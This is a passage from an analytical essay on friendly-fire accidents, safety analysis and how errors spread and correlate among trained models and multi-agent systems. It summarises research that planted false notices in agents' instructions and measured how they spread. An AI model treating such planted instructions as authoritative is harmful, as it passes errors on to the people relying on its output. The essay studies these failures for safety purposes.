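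Leveson turned the model into a method for finding hazards before an accident, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts start from a loss they want to prevent, here the death of a friendly aircrew, and name the hazard that leads to it, a missile flying at a friendly aircraft. They then draw who controls whom. In the example network the approvers control the weapon-assignment model, which controls the launchers. Finally they take each order in the drawing and ask in what circumstances it would be unsafe. For the order to fire, there are four possibilities:

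| What goes wrong with the order | An example |
|---|---|
| Nobody sends it | A hostile drone reaches the town |
| It goes out when it should not | A launcher fires at a rescue helicopter |
| It comes too early or too late | The launcher hits the drone over a hospital instead of over fields |
| It stays in force too long | A launcher keeps firing after the approvers have withdrawn their approval |

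In the helicopter case, the approvers correctly accept track 17, a hostile drone, as a target. Before the launcher fires, a helicopter crosses the drone's path and the fusion model swaps their track numbers. The assignment model has a valid approval for track 17, so it sends the order to fire. Because the approval is tied to the track number, the order now targets the helicopter. The sensors were accurate and the approvers made the right choice. The fusion model's makers allow for occasional swaps because they know that no tracker avoids them entirely.

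If the drone flies at 50 metres a second and the helicopter at 70, they approach each other at up to 120 metres a second. A helicopter 1,440 metres away at approval can therefore reach the drone in the 12 seconds before launch. To prevent this, the analysts require that an approval lapse whenever another track comes close enough for a swap, and that the approvers then look again. Approvals would keep lapsing when drones attack in a tight group, so the designers would need a separate rule for dense raids.

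Something like this may have contributed to the loss of the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma argued in 2001 that the data link between the American ships had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to another aircraft. When the captain asked about the old number, he got an answer about the other aircraft, which was descending, while the airliner was climbing.

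An analyst can write the constraint without knowing how the fusion model works inside, which is useful when the model is trained. But the method doesn't produce probabilities, and it covers only the scenarios somebody thinks of.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board. An AWACS radar aircraft was responsible for controlling both flights. An Air Force accident board investigated for six weeks, and GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviewed the board's work for Congress. Leveson, Allen and Storey used the case to try out Leveson's accident model in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*.

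The helicopters entered the no-fly zone first, checked in with the AWACS crew and landed at the town of Zakhu. They kept using the radio frequency and the identification friend or foe (IFF) code for flights outside the zone. In IFF, one aircraft sends a radio challenge and a friendly one automatically replies with a code. Half an hour later the helicopters took off for Irbil, deep in the zone, and told the AWACS crew. The radar then lost them among the mountains. The AWACS computer kept moving their track at its last known speed, without the letter H that marked helicopters.

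The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters had entered. They were supposed to check the zone before any other coalition aircraft entered, and nobody had told them that the Army helicopters were exempt from that rule. Two minutes later, the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow contact that did not return the code for the zone. A second type of challenge, which every coalition aircraft should have answered, brought a friendly reply for only about a second. He reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The first time, a controller said there was nothing on the radar there, and the second time, a controller confirmed a radar return but did not mention friendly helicopters.

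Each pilot made one fast pass. The lead pilot took the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered, "Tally two," and both pilots fired. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

Leveson and colleagues conclude that all the equipment worked as intended, except perhaps the IFF. The procedures for using the equipment did not fit together. The F-15s used new radios that resisted jamming, and the helicopters had older ones. F-15 pilots had a list of aircraft types for which they should switch to a plain radio mode, but Black Hawks weren't on it, so the two crews could not have talked just by changing frequency. The F-16 squadron received the helicopters' schedules because its leader had made a special effort to get them, but the F-15 squadron did not. The task force commander flew with the F-16s and assumed that everyone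 had the same information. Comparing two documents could have revealed each of these mismatches, but the Army and Air Force chains of command met only near the top.

The link that shared the AWACS display with commanders on the ground was meant to spread information, but it may also have given the crew a reason to delete some. At his court-martial, the senior director said the crew had dropped the helicopters' symbol because he did not want to show the commanders a helicopter in the wrong place. He was defending himself, so his explanation may be incomplete.

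The other problems were too little connection and poor use of the connections that existed. In an opinion that GAO reprinted, the head of the accident board found "no effective coordination" of helicopters and other aircraft in the zone. He also found that the AWACS crew had electronic information about friendly aircraft near the contacts, but he found no evidence that anyone noticed it or acted on it. Commanders responded by improving the network. They gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters and put the helicopters' flight times in the daily orders. Both measures would have helped on 14 April, although the most important information had already reached the AWACS crew, who did not pass it on.

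Some officials blamed mainly individuals. An Air Force task force concluded that the accident happened because the AWACS crew did not give an accurate picture of the situation and the pilots misidentified their target. GAO added evidence against the pilots. The rules required them to report an unidentified aircraft to a senior officer on the AWACS, who had authority to stop the attack. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from an officer in that role to break off. GAO also found that the board had wrongly blamed the missing IFF replies on the helicopters' incorrect code. The Air Force never fully explained why the replies were missing.

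The slow helicopters posed no danger to the F-15s, so the pilots had time to ask. Their haste matters, and it shows that people can tighten coupling by themselves, but it doesn't explain the missing radios and schedules. Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) offers "practical drift" as an explanation, and it fits the case well. Over three years, each unit had replaced written rules with local habits that worked. This did no harm while the units had little to do with each other, but that morning they suddenly depended on one another, and each expected the others to follow the written rules.

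### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary of its classified report.

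According to McCarthy's timeline, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq late on 22 March. As it descended towards its base in Kuwait, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. Its crew believed they were under attack and fired. The British inquiry listed a presumed fault in the aircraft's IFF among the contributory factors.

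One of those factors was the battery's isolation, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, according to the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. It also found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

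The F/A-18 was lost eleven days later, in a different way. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot crews had by then begun to keep their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was still in its automatic mode, so it fired although no one had ordered an attack. Keeping the launchers on standby and readying them for a possible missile were both sensible, but the combination left no human step between "ready" and "fire". Leveson's method should find this kind of gap.

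CNAS (2017) called the causes of the two shootdowns "a complex mix of human and machine failures". The Defense Science Board named three shortcomings. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share one picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

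The harm can be explained partly by how far friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles, none of which did any damage. If the software had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would have been right about 99.995 percent of them but still produced two false alarms. Two of Patriot's eleven targets would then have been friendly, which matches the actual number.

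The inquiries found too little connection between Patriot and the rest of the force. The Defense Science Board reported that communication links were missing, along with the means to match tracks from different sensors, and it recommended improving the shared picture. Adding a link without that matching might have given the batteries more duplicate tracks, like the two from one aircraft in the example network. But inside the battery, sensing was tied too closely to firing, which left people too little room to intervene, and the board wanted more operator control there.

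### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea, the *Harry S. Truman*, and narrowly missed another. Nobody was killed or seriously hurt. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's 152-page command investigation, which found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

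The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that night, then spent hours defending itself against drones and cruise missiles. As the jets flew back, the watch changed in the cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew follows tracks and controls weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. They saw the returning aircraft as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have shown them otherwise. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share tracks, kept dropping out. It also describes a voice call of "Stop shooting at us", and reports that word of possible friendly fire was passing through command channels while the ship could still fire.

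A hypothetical calculation shows how much the missing warning about the IFF could matter. Suppose that nine out of ten aircraft approaching the ship are friendly, that hostile aircraft never answer a challenge, and that friendly aircraft answer 98 percent of the time when the equipment works. A silent aircraft then has a 15 percent probability of being friendly (0.018 out of 0.118). If a fault lets only 20 percent of friendly replies through, that probability rises to 88 percent (0.72 out of 0.82). The operators would see the same thing on the screen in both cases, so if they didn't know about the fault, they would conclude that a silent aircraft was probably hostile when it was probably friendly.

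Poor connection contributed to this accident, and a steadier link and a working IFF might have helped. But the Navy's public findings, which Janes quotes, concern people rather than data links: the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the group, its crew lacked "forceful backup", and the group lacked cohesion. Forceful backup means that crew members speak up when they think a colleague is wrong, which better radios don't ensure. A bad link can also do more harm than no link, because people who know they have no link will not draw conclusions from receiving nothing.

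### Drone boats off California, 2025

The US Navy's 2025 trials of uncrewed boats are the closest of these cases to direct interaction between machines. They also have the weakest public evidence, which comes from the press rather than an official inquiry. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, one boat stalled during a test in July, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Different companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, built the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

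A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated and the boat's captain was thrown into the water, according to StratNews Global's *US Navy’s Drone Fleet To Counter China Faces Major Setbacks*. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) mentions communication failures, human error and a need to coordinate onboard systems better with external software.

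That points to poor connection, but the public reports don't establish whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, received no message about it or received a wrong command. This is the main thing to know about an interaction accident. If the stalled boat could have broadcast its position and the other had responded to the warning, one more link might have prevented the collision. But in the towing accident, a link may have carried the unwanted command.

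### From these cases to trained models

People and fixed software made most of the decisions in these accidents. The cases are good evidence of problems between nodes, such as missing radios, unshared schedules, a watch crew that didn't pass on a fault, and an order whose effect depended on the system's mode. Putting a trained model at one of the nodes wouldn't remove those problems; even with an image recogniser, for example, the F-15s would still have lacked the helicopters' flight schedule.

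The cases do not show how often trained models err, how crews would treat their advice, or whether several models would make the same mistake, which depends on shared flaws in their data or design. Investigators can also read fixed software after an accident and find the rule that classified the Tornado as a missile, whereas a trained model may not contain any single rule like that.

The 1994 Black Hawk accident closely parallels one way AI models fail. Leveson and colleagues report that the F-15 pilots had seen few pictures of Army helicopters, all taken from the ground and none showing a Black Hawk with extra fuel tanks on its wings. In the accident, they saw the helicopters from above, with the tanks fitted. Engineers would call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A model trained on the same pictures might also have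 failed, but only tests could show whether it would have produced a low confidence score or classified the helicopters as Hinds.

The selection of cases also favours networking. Investigators of friendly fire look for information the shooter lacked, so they tend to find missing connections. An accident in which one false track spread smoothly to twenty launchers would be evidence against networking. No such case appears here, perhaps only because few networks have so far been connected well enough to produce one.

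### The reply from high-reliability research

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts spent time on US aircraft carriers, where launching and landing jets on a crowded deck is both complex and tightly coupled. They found far fewer serious accidents than they expected. They attributed this to constant training, to having several people watch each critical step, and to giving authority in an emergency to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor who saw danger could stop a landing.

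They reply to Perrow that organisation can compensate for a dangerous design, but only under certain conditions. The same people must practise together often on equipment that changes little, and they must hear about near misses quickly. Nobody should suffer for raising an alarm, and leaders must put safety above output when the two conflict.

These conditions were missing in the accidents above. *Gettysburg* was escorting the kind of ship the Berkeley group had admired, but the cruiser and the strike group had trained together too little. The AWACS crew in 1994 were on their first day as a team and had done one simulator session instead of two, with some members absent. An experienced "shadow" crew flew along to help, but one of its members was taking a break in the galley, and another read a book and took a nap. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who compared the two schools in *The Limits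 of Safety* (1993), warned that redundancy can fail in this way because people relax when they think someone else is watching.

A clean safety record can also mislead. Before the shootdown, the operation over northern Iraq had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. By a standard statistical rule, no accidents in n hours is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as 3/n, which here is about one accident every 17,000 hours. The Joint Chiefs' chairman said a series of human, procedural and technical safeguards had failed in "one terrible moment". Leveson and colleagues point out that there had been many close calls over flight discipline, and that commanders had called a safety meeting about them a week before the shootdown. People were noticing near misses, as high-reliability researchers recommend, but too late or with too little effect.

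High-reliability research gives good advice for a network whose members stay together, but it fits a kill web less well, because a sensor crew, a program and a launcher crew may be linked for the first time during the attack. Frequent model updates also make crews' experience outdated. A crew that has learned over six months when to distrust the recommender may have to learn it again after the next update.

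### Losing capacity gradually

Advocates of networks argue that a loosely coupled network loses one sensor or launcher at a time and keeps working at reduced capacity, while a single platform that breaks is useless until somebody repairs it.

How far this is true depends on the layout. If each machine works 95 percent of the time and fails independently, the example network has on average about 81 percent of its firepower, but it has none in the 14 percent of the time when at least one of its three models is down. If the town instead buys four separate posts, each with a sensor, its own three models and a launcher, each post is a single chain that works 77 percent of the time, so on average 77 percent of the firepower is available. The chance that all four posts are down at once is 0.226⁴, about 0.3 percent, or roughly one in 400, compared with one in seven for the network. If all four posts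 run identical software with the same flaw, most of that advantage disappears.

So a network loses capability gradually only if its parts can work alone and don't all depend on one node. The people using it must also know what they have lost, which the new watch on *Gettysburg* did not.

When a network degrades, the abilities that keep the weapon safe should not be the first to go. The Patriot battery in Kuwait had its radar and launchers but lacked proper links to the rest of the force, so it could still fire but was worse at telling friend from foe. By the advocates' standard it had degraded gracefully, but the Tornado's crew would have been safer if the battery had failed completely. A network designed to lose capacity gradually therefore needs limits on firing that tighten as identification gets worse. An air-defence battery, for example, could hold fire on anything that might be an aircraft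 until someone with a wider picture confirms what it is, although a real missile would then sometimes get through.

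## How errors spread and correlate among learning components

A firing limit that tightens as identification gets worse requires a way to measure how good the identification is. In a network of trained models, that measure is usually a confidence score, which one model attaches to its output and the next takes as input. The score can be badly wrong even when every machine is working normally.

The example network's three models work one after another, and none can do another's job. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) describes the same weakness in teams of AI agents, where splitting a task adds no redundancy because every part has to be right.

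### Errors handed down the chain

Suppose a sensor's report is right 95 percent of the time, and each of the three models passes it on correctly 95 percent of the time and reverses it otherwise. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) shows that in such a chain, the difference between the probabilities of being right and wrong (initially 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90) is multiplied by a fixed factor at every handover, here also 0.90. After three handovers the difference is 0.90⁴, or 0.656, so the final output is right only 83 percent of the time. A handover can improve a report only if the model adds evidence of its own, such as a second look at the radar data.

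Assuming a fixed error rate is optimistic, because a trained model's error rate depends on its input. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested and adjusted only in temperate Europe, which could make it perform worse elsewhere. Both examples are hypothetical, but the brittleness they illustrate is well documented.

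In a chain of models, distribution shift in one model's inputs can change its outputs and so cause distribution shift in the next model's inputs. Suppose fog blurs the thermal camera's pictures, and the fusion model starts rating many light aircraft at about 50 percent likely to be hostile. In training it nearly always gave very high or very low ratings, so the recommender has rarely ranked a track rated near 50 percent. Because the recommender never receives the pictures themselves, its developers would have to test it on what the fusion model produces in fog.

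Errors inherited from earlier steps can do more damage than the new errors a model makes. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested a small language model on tasks with more and more steps. As the tasks got longer, the success rate fell from 70 percent to 54 percent when each step started from the correct result of the previous one, and to 17 percent when the model had to build on its own earlier results.

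### What 0.9 means to the next model

A confidence score of 0.9 is well calibrated if nine in ten of the aircraft that receive it are hostile. Whether the score is well calibrated depends on how common hostile aircraft are. Suppose the developers calibrated the fusion model on data in which half the aircraft were hostile. The odds before any evidence were then 1 to 1, so a score of 0.9 means that the sensor evidence favours "hostile" by 9 to 1. Over a town where only one aircraft in ten is hostile, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same evidence raises them to 1 to 1, so half the aircraft that score 0.9 are hostile. If only one aircraft in a hundred is hostile, about 8 percent of those that score 0.9 are hostile.

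The recommender can't detect this, because 0.9 is an ordinary input. If it then labels every track above 0.5 "hostile" and passes on only the label, the assignment model can't distinguish a score of 0.51 from one of 0.99. Sending the score with the base rate behind it would help, but the message format needs fields for both, and the next model must be trained to use them.

Chains of language models often pass on even less information. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, describe a setup in which each agent gets only the previous agent's text, without a confidence score or any indication of where a claim came from.

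High scores don't show whether models make the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models chose some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, and did so consistently when asked repeatedly. The comparison covered just 46 questions and some of its results were not statistically significant, so it suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure it.

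### Models that learn from models

Labelling data by hand is slow, so developers may train one model on another's output. For example, the recommender's developers might use the fusion model's archived identifications as training labels. If the fusion model had always classed a certain air ambulance as hostile, the recommender would learn the same error, and later agreement between the two models about an air ambulance would not be evidence that either was right.

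People can be part of the same loop. The Army's Colorado programme uses soldiers' responses to a model's recommendations to train it. If the soldiers accept nearly everything, the model learns mostly from its own earlier choices. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained over several generations on earlier models' output lose the rare cases first. The rescue helicopter over the example town would be one of those cases.

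Using a model's labels as the answer key in a test has a similar effect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had one language model grade others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was larger for models from the grader's own company.

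### Experiments with planted errors

Most experiments on how errors grow between models use language-model agents, programs that plan and carry out the steps of a task. Singh and Pawar had four agents work in sequence to write financial reports. A researcher agent took figures from company filings, an analyst used them in calculations, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose without seeing the filings. After the first stage, a program altered 346 figures, typically changing an amount by 15 to 40 percent.

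A separate model looking for suspicious claims caught 72.0 percent of these errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9 percent in the last one's. By then the agents had turned a wrong cost into a growth rate and used the growth rate to explain the company's difficulties. In a further experiment, automatic checks after every handover left 16.2 percent of the errors in the finished reports. Running the same check only at the end left 58.4 percent, slightly less than the 60.7 percent left with no check. The check after the first agent caught three-quarters of the errors by itself.

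Those checks compared each figure with a known correct value, which nobody has for an unidentified aircraft. The nearest equivalent in air defence is to compare each track with the raw sensor reports before any component ranks it. The checks also lowered the quality of the agents' reports, which Singh and Pawar scored at 3.93 on a scale of 1 to 5, against 4.44 with only a final check, mostly because agents left gaps where a check had removed a figure.

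The arrangement of agents also affects how far an error spreads. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used software frameworks by planting a plausible but outdated notice in the first agent's instructions. Two frameworks arranged agents in a chain, two in a star around a coordinating hub, and two in a mesh where every agent received all messages. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even where some were assigned to review the others' work. The error moved along the chains one agent at a time and spread throughout the meshes within three message steps. In the stars, an error planted at the hub reached every agent, while one planted at an outer agent reached 10 percent of agents in one framework and 16 percent in the other. The fusion model is the hub of the example network, so its errors have the widest reach.

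Xie and colleagues fit this spread with two numbers: β, the chance that an agent picks up the error from another in one round, and δ, the chance that an agent drops it. In a mesh of n agents, the error grows at first if β(n − 1) is greater than δ. Their fitted values for a mesh were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so with five agents β(n − 1) is 1.48, about sixty times δ. The test was harsh because developers train language models to follow instructions and nothing in the task contradicted the notice. A radar measures an aircraft again every few seconds, which should make δ much higher for a false position. Repeated measurement may raise δ little for a false identity, because the next measurement usually shows the same ambiguous object.

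Some errors do not spread. *OrchestraBench* (2026) introduced one error at the start of chains of three to seven stages, in 750 runs with a Claude model. False context corrupted every later stage, while a failed call to a software tool corrupted none, because the agent did the calculation itself. A node that can return to the original data may be able to stop an error, which is a reason to give the recommender access to more than finished tracks.

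*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of teams with single agents, tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, each with the same computing budget. Its overall results are less alarming than its best-known numbers. Single agents succeeded 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.0 percent for agents that worked separately and pooled their output, 46.3 percent for agents under a coordinator, and 47.7 percent for agents that debated with one another. Results varied enormously between tasks. A coordinator raised success by 81 percent on financial analysis, which divides naturally into separate strands, but every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on a planning game whose steps had to follow in order.

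The same paper reports error amplification of 17.2 times for separate agents and 4.4 times for coordinated ones. Those figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents generated. Judging by the success rates, separate agents failed 63 percent of the time and single agents 53 percent, a ratio of 1.2. A program joined the separate agents' outputs together without a vote, so their poor score is not evidence against voting.

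Splitting a job into stages can reduce accuracy even without a fault. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), a pipeline with no planted fault did worse than a single call to the same model for three of the four models tested. In one case, the pipeline scored 57 percent and the single call 83 percent. A weapon network has to be spread out because its sensors and launchers are in different places, but its designers don't have to use three trained models where one would be enough.

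### What a vote is worth

The best statistical argument for networking concerns several nodes doing the same job. Suppose that three sensors each report a friendly aircraft as hostile with probability p = 0.05, and that the network accepts "hostile" when at least two of them agree. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7 percent, a seventh of one sensor's rate. Misses fall as well: if each sensor recognises 95 percent of hostile aircraft, at least two out of three recognise 99.3 percent. Suppose also that one aircraft in ten is hostile. Then an aircraft that one sensor calls hostile really is hostile 68 percent of the time, and an aircraft that wins the vote 94 percent of the time. No lone munition with a single sensor can match that.

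A common-cause failure, in which several nodes fail together because they share a flaw, a data source or a condition, takes away much of this benefit. Let c be the fraction of each sensor's error that comes from a shared cause, and let q = (1 − c)p be the rest. The vote is then wrong with probability

cp + (1 − cp)(3q² − 2q³).

With c = 0.2, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0047, or about 1.5 percent. A fifth of each sensor's error has doubled the error of the vote. Adding sensors doesn't remove it:

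| Share of error with a common cause | Two-of-three vote wrong | Three-of-five vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| One fifth | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| One half | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar lower limit on the error rate of votes among language models. By its formula, if each model errs 5 percent of the time and the hidden scores behind their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the vote is still wrong 1 percent of the time even with an unlimited number of models.

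This can happen even if the sensors share no parts. Suppose fog is present 10 percent of the time, and each sensor is wrong 32 percent of the time in fog and 2 percent of the time in clear air. Each sensor's average error rate is still 5 percent, and the errors are independent within each type of weather. But the vote is wrong 24 percent of the time in fog and 0.1 percent in clear air, or 2.5 percent overall. A manufacturer could truthfully quote a 5 percent error rate for each sensor, but a buyer who used that figure in the formula for independent errors would expect less than a third of the false alarms that occur.

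### One report counted twice

Two reports are completely dependent when they are really the same report. In the earlier example, one aircraft in ten is hostile, the hit rate is 95 percent and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. By Bayes' rule, a report of "hostile" multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 0.95/0.05 = 19. This raises them from 1/9 to 19/9, which is a probability of 68 percent.

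Now suppose the radar sends its report straight to the fusion model and also to a neighbouring battery, which forwards it as part of its own track. If the fusion model treats the two reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by 19 again. The odds become 361/9, a probability of 98 percent, even though no sensor has seen anything new. About a third of the aircraft that the network rates as 98 percent likely to be hostile are in fact friendly, but to an approver looking at the screen, each appears almost certain to be hostile.

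Networks that draw on many kinds of source are especially exposed to correlated errors. Wood and colleagues list satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-identification signals and social media posts among the inputs to Palantir's MetaConstellation. A satellite picture and a post about the same convoy can look like independent evidence even when the post's writer got the information from a news story based on the picture.

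One defence against double counting is to record where data came from. Every report carries the identity of the original sensor and the time of the observation, and the fusion node counts each observation once. Link 16 uses a simpler rule, under which one unit reports each track and the others hold back theirs. This prevents most duplicates but discards the other units' measurements. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability shares radar measurements instead of finished tracks, which puts much more data on the links. A fusion node can't trace the observations behind a track when an ally sends only the finished track and won't reveal which sensors produced it.

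Xie and colleagues built a version for language-model agents. It splits each message into separate claims, records where each came from, and blocks any claim that contradicts a confirmed one. It kept planted falsehoods out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. Full checking takes time and computing power, so one setting applies it only to claims from hubs.

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, works even when nobody knows how far two estimates overlap. Ordinary fusion adds up the information in two position estimates with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂:

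1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead, with a weight w between 0 and 1 that makes the combined error as small as possible:

1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂².

If two position estimates each have an error of 100 metres, ordinary fusion gives a combined error of 71 metres. That is correct if the estimates are independent but too low if they are the same estimate received twice. Covariance intersection gives 100 metres, which is safe in both cases but loses the improvement available from independent estimates. The loss is smaller when the sensors complement each other. If one radar is accurate to 10 metres north–south and 100 metres east–west, and a second radar is the reverse, ordinary fusion gives an error of 10 metres in both directions and covariance intersection gives 14.

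The same kind of averaging can be used for identity. It would correctly keep the estimate at 68 percent for the aircraft that was reported twice. But it would also give 68 percent for an aircraft that two independent sensors had called hostile, where 98 percent is correct, so some real attackers would get through.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies can make the same errors, so buying from several companies does not guarantee that errors will be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of 349 language models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second, compared with 13 and 33 percent for random choice. Errors were more alike between models from the same developer, and also between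 more accurate models, even when their designs and developers differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such overlap into a number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number is

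k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

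The same result appears on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three leading developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

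*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that errors in committees of different models were weakly enough correlated for voting to help, including when the input was manipulated. When a committee does worse than its best member, the comparison also slightly overstates the advantage of using a single model, because a buyer doesn't always know beforehand which member will be best.

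### From office tasks to weapons

The arithmetic of votes and repeated reports applies unchanged to weapons because it depends only on the probabilities, but the measured rates do not carry over. Most come from language models, many since superseded, that answer questions or pass prose to one another, whereas the nodes of an air-defence network mostly exchange formatted messages containing numbers. Multiple-choice questions also present every model with the same tempting wrong answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues note that their tasks included no robots or other physical systems. Even for office software, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how errors spread and how diverse agent teams really are as open research questions.

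Wood and colleagues warn that criticism of one type of military AI doesn't always apply to another, and the parts of a network differ a good deal. The experiments are a fair guide to Maven's language functions, which read and summarise text much as the tested agents did. They are a weaker guide to a fusion model that combines radar reports. More direct evidence exists for image recognition. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that image-recognition networks of quite different designs made very similar errors, while the errors of people and networks overlapped little more than they would by chance. Two recognisers trained on the same pictures of tanks are unlikely to err independently, but nobody appears to have published the correlation for fielded ones.

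### Measuring and buying independence

Testers can measure the correlation between sensors' errors by counting joint errors in cases with known answers. If two sensors each misreport 5 percent of friendly aircraft independently, both should be wrong about 25 times in 10,000. If a fifth of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, both should be wrong about 116 times in 10,000. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19, at which three sensors are worth about 2.2 independent ones. A trial with 100 friendly aircraft has too few to tell these cases apart, since the expected numbers of joint errors are 0.25 and 1.2. With 1,000 aircraft they are 2.5 and 12, which is usually enough of a difference. As the fog example shows, testers need separate counts for each kind of weather, and they need far more friendly aircraft than most exercises can supply.

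In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to predict which models will tend to fail together without first observing their failures. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed each pair's answers together, since answers with patterns in common compress into a smaller file. After correcting for character frequencies, they compared the pairs on ten separate sets of test questions. Shared failure beyond chance fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Similarity of meaning, a more obvious measure, showed almost no such difference. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance, and the method has not yet been tried on radar or image models.

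Using sensors that rely on different physics is probably the most dependable way to avoid shared errors. A thermal camera and a radar can both be wrong about a helicopter, but seldom for the same reason. With trained models, a different supplier's name is not enough, and the buyer has to ask for separately collected training data, a different design and a different team. When several models come from one family, *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving the family a single vote, so that five near-copies can't outvote two independent models.

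Using separate teams does not by itself make programs fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification, for the simple task of deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because their programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

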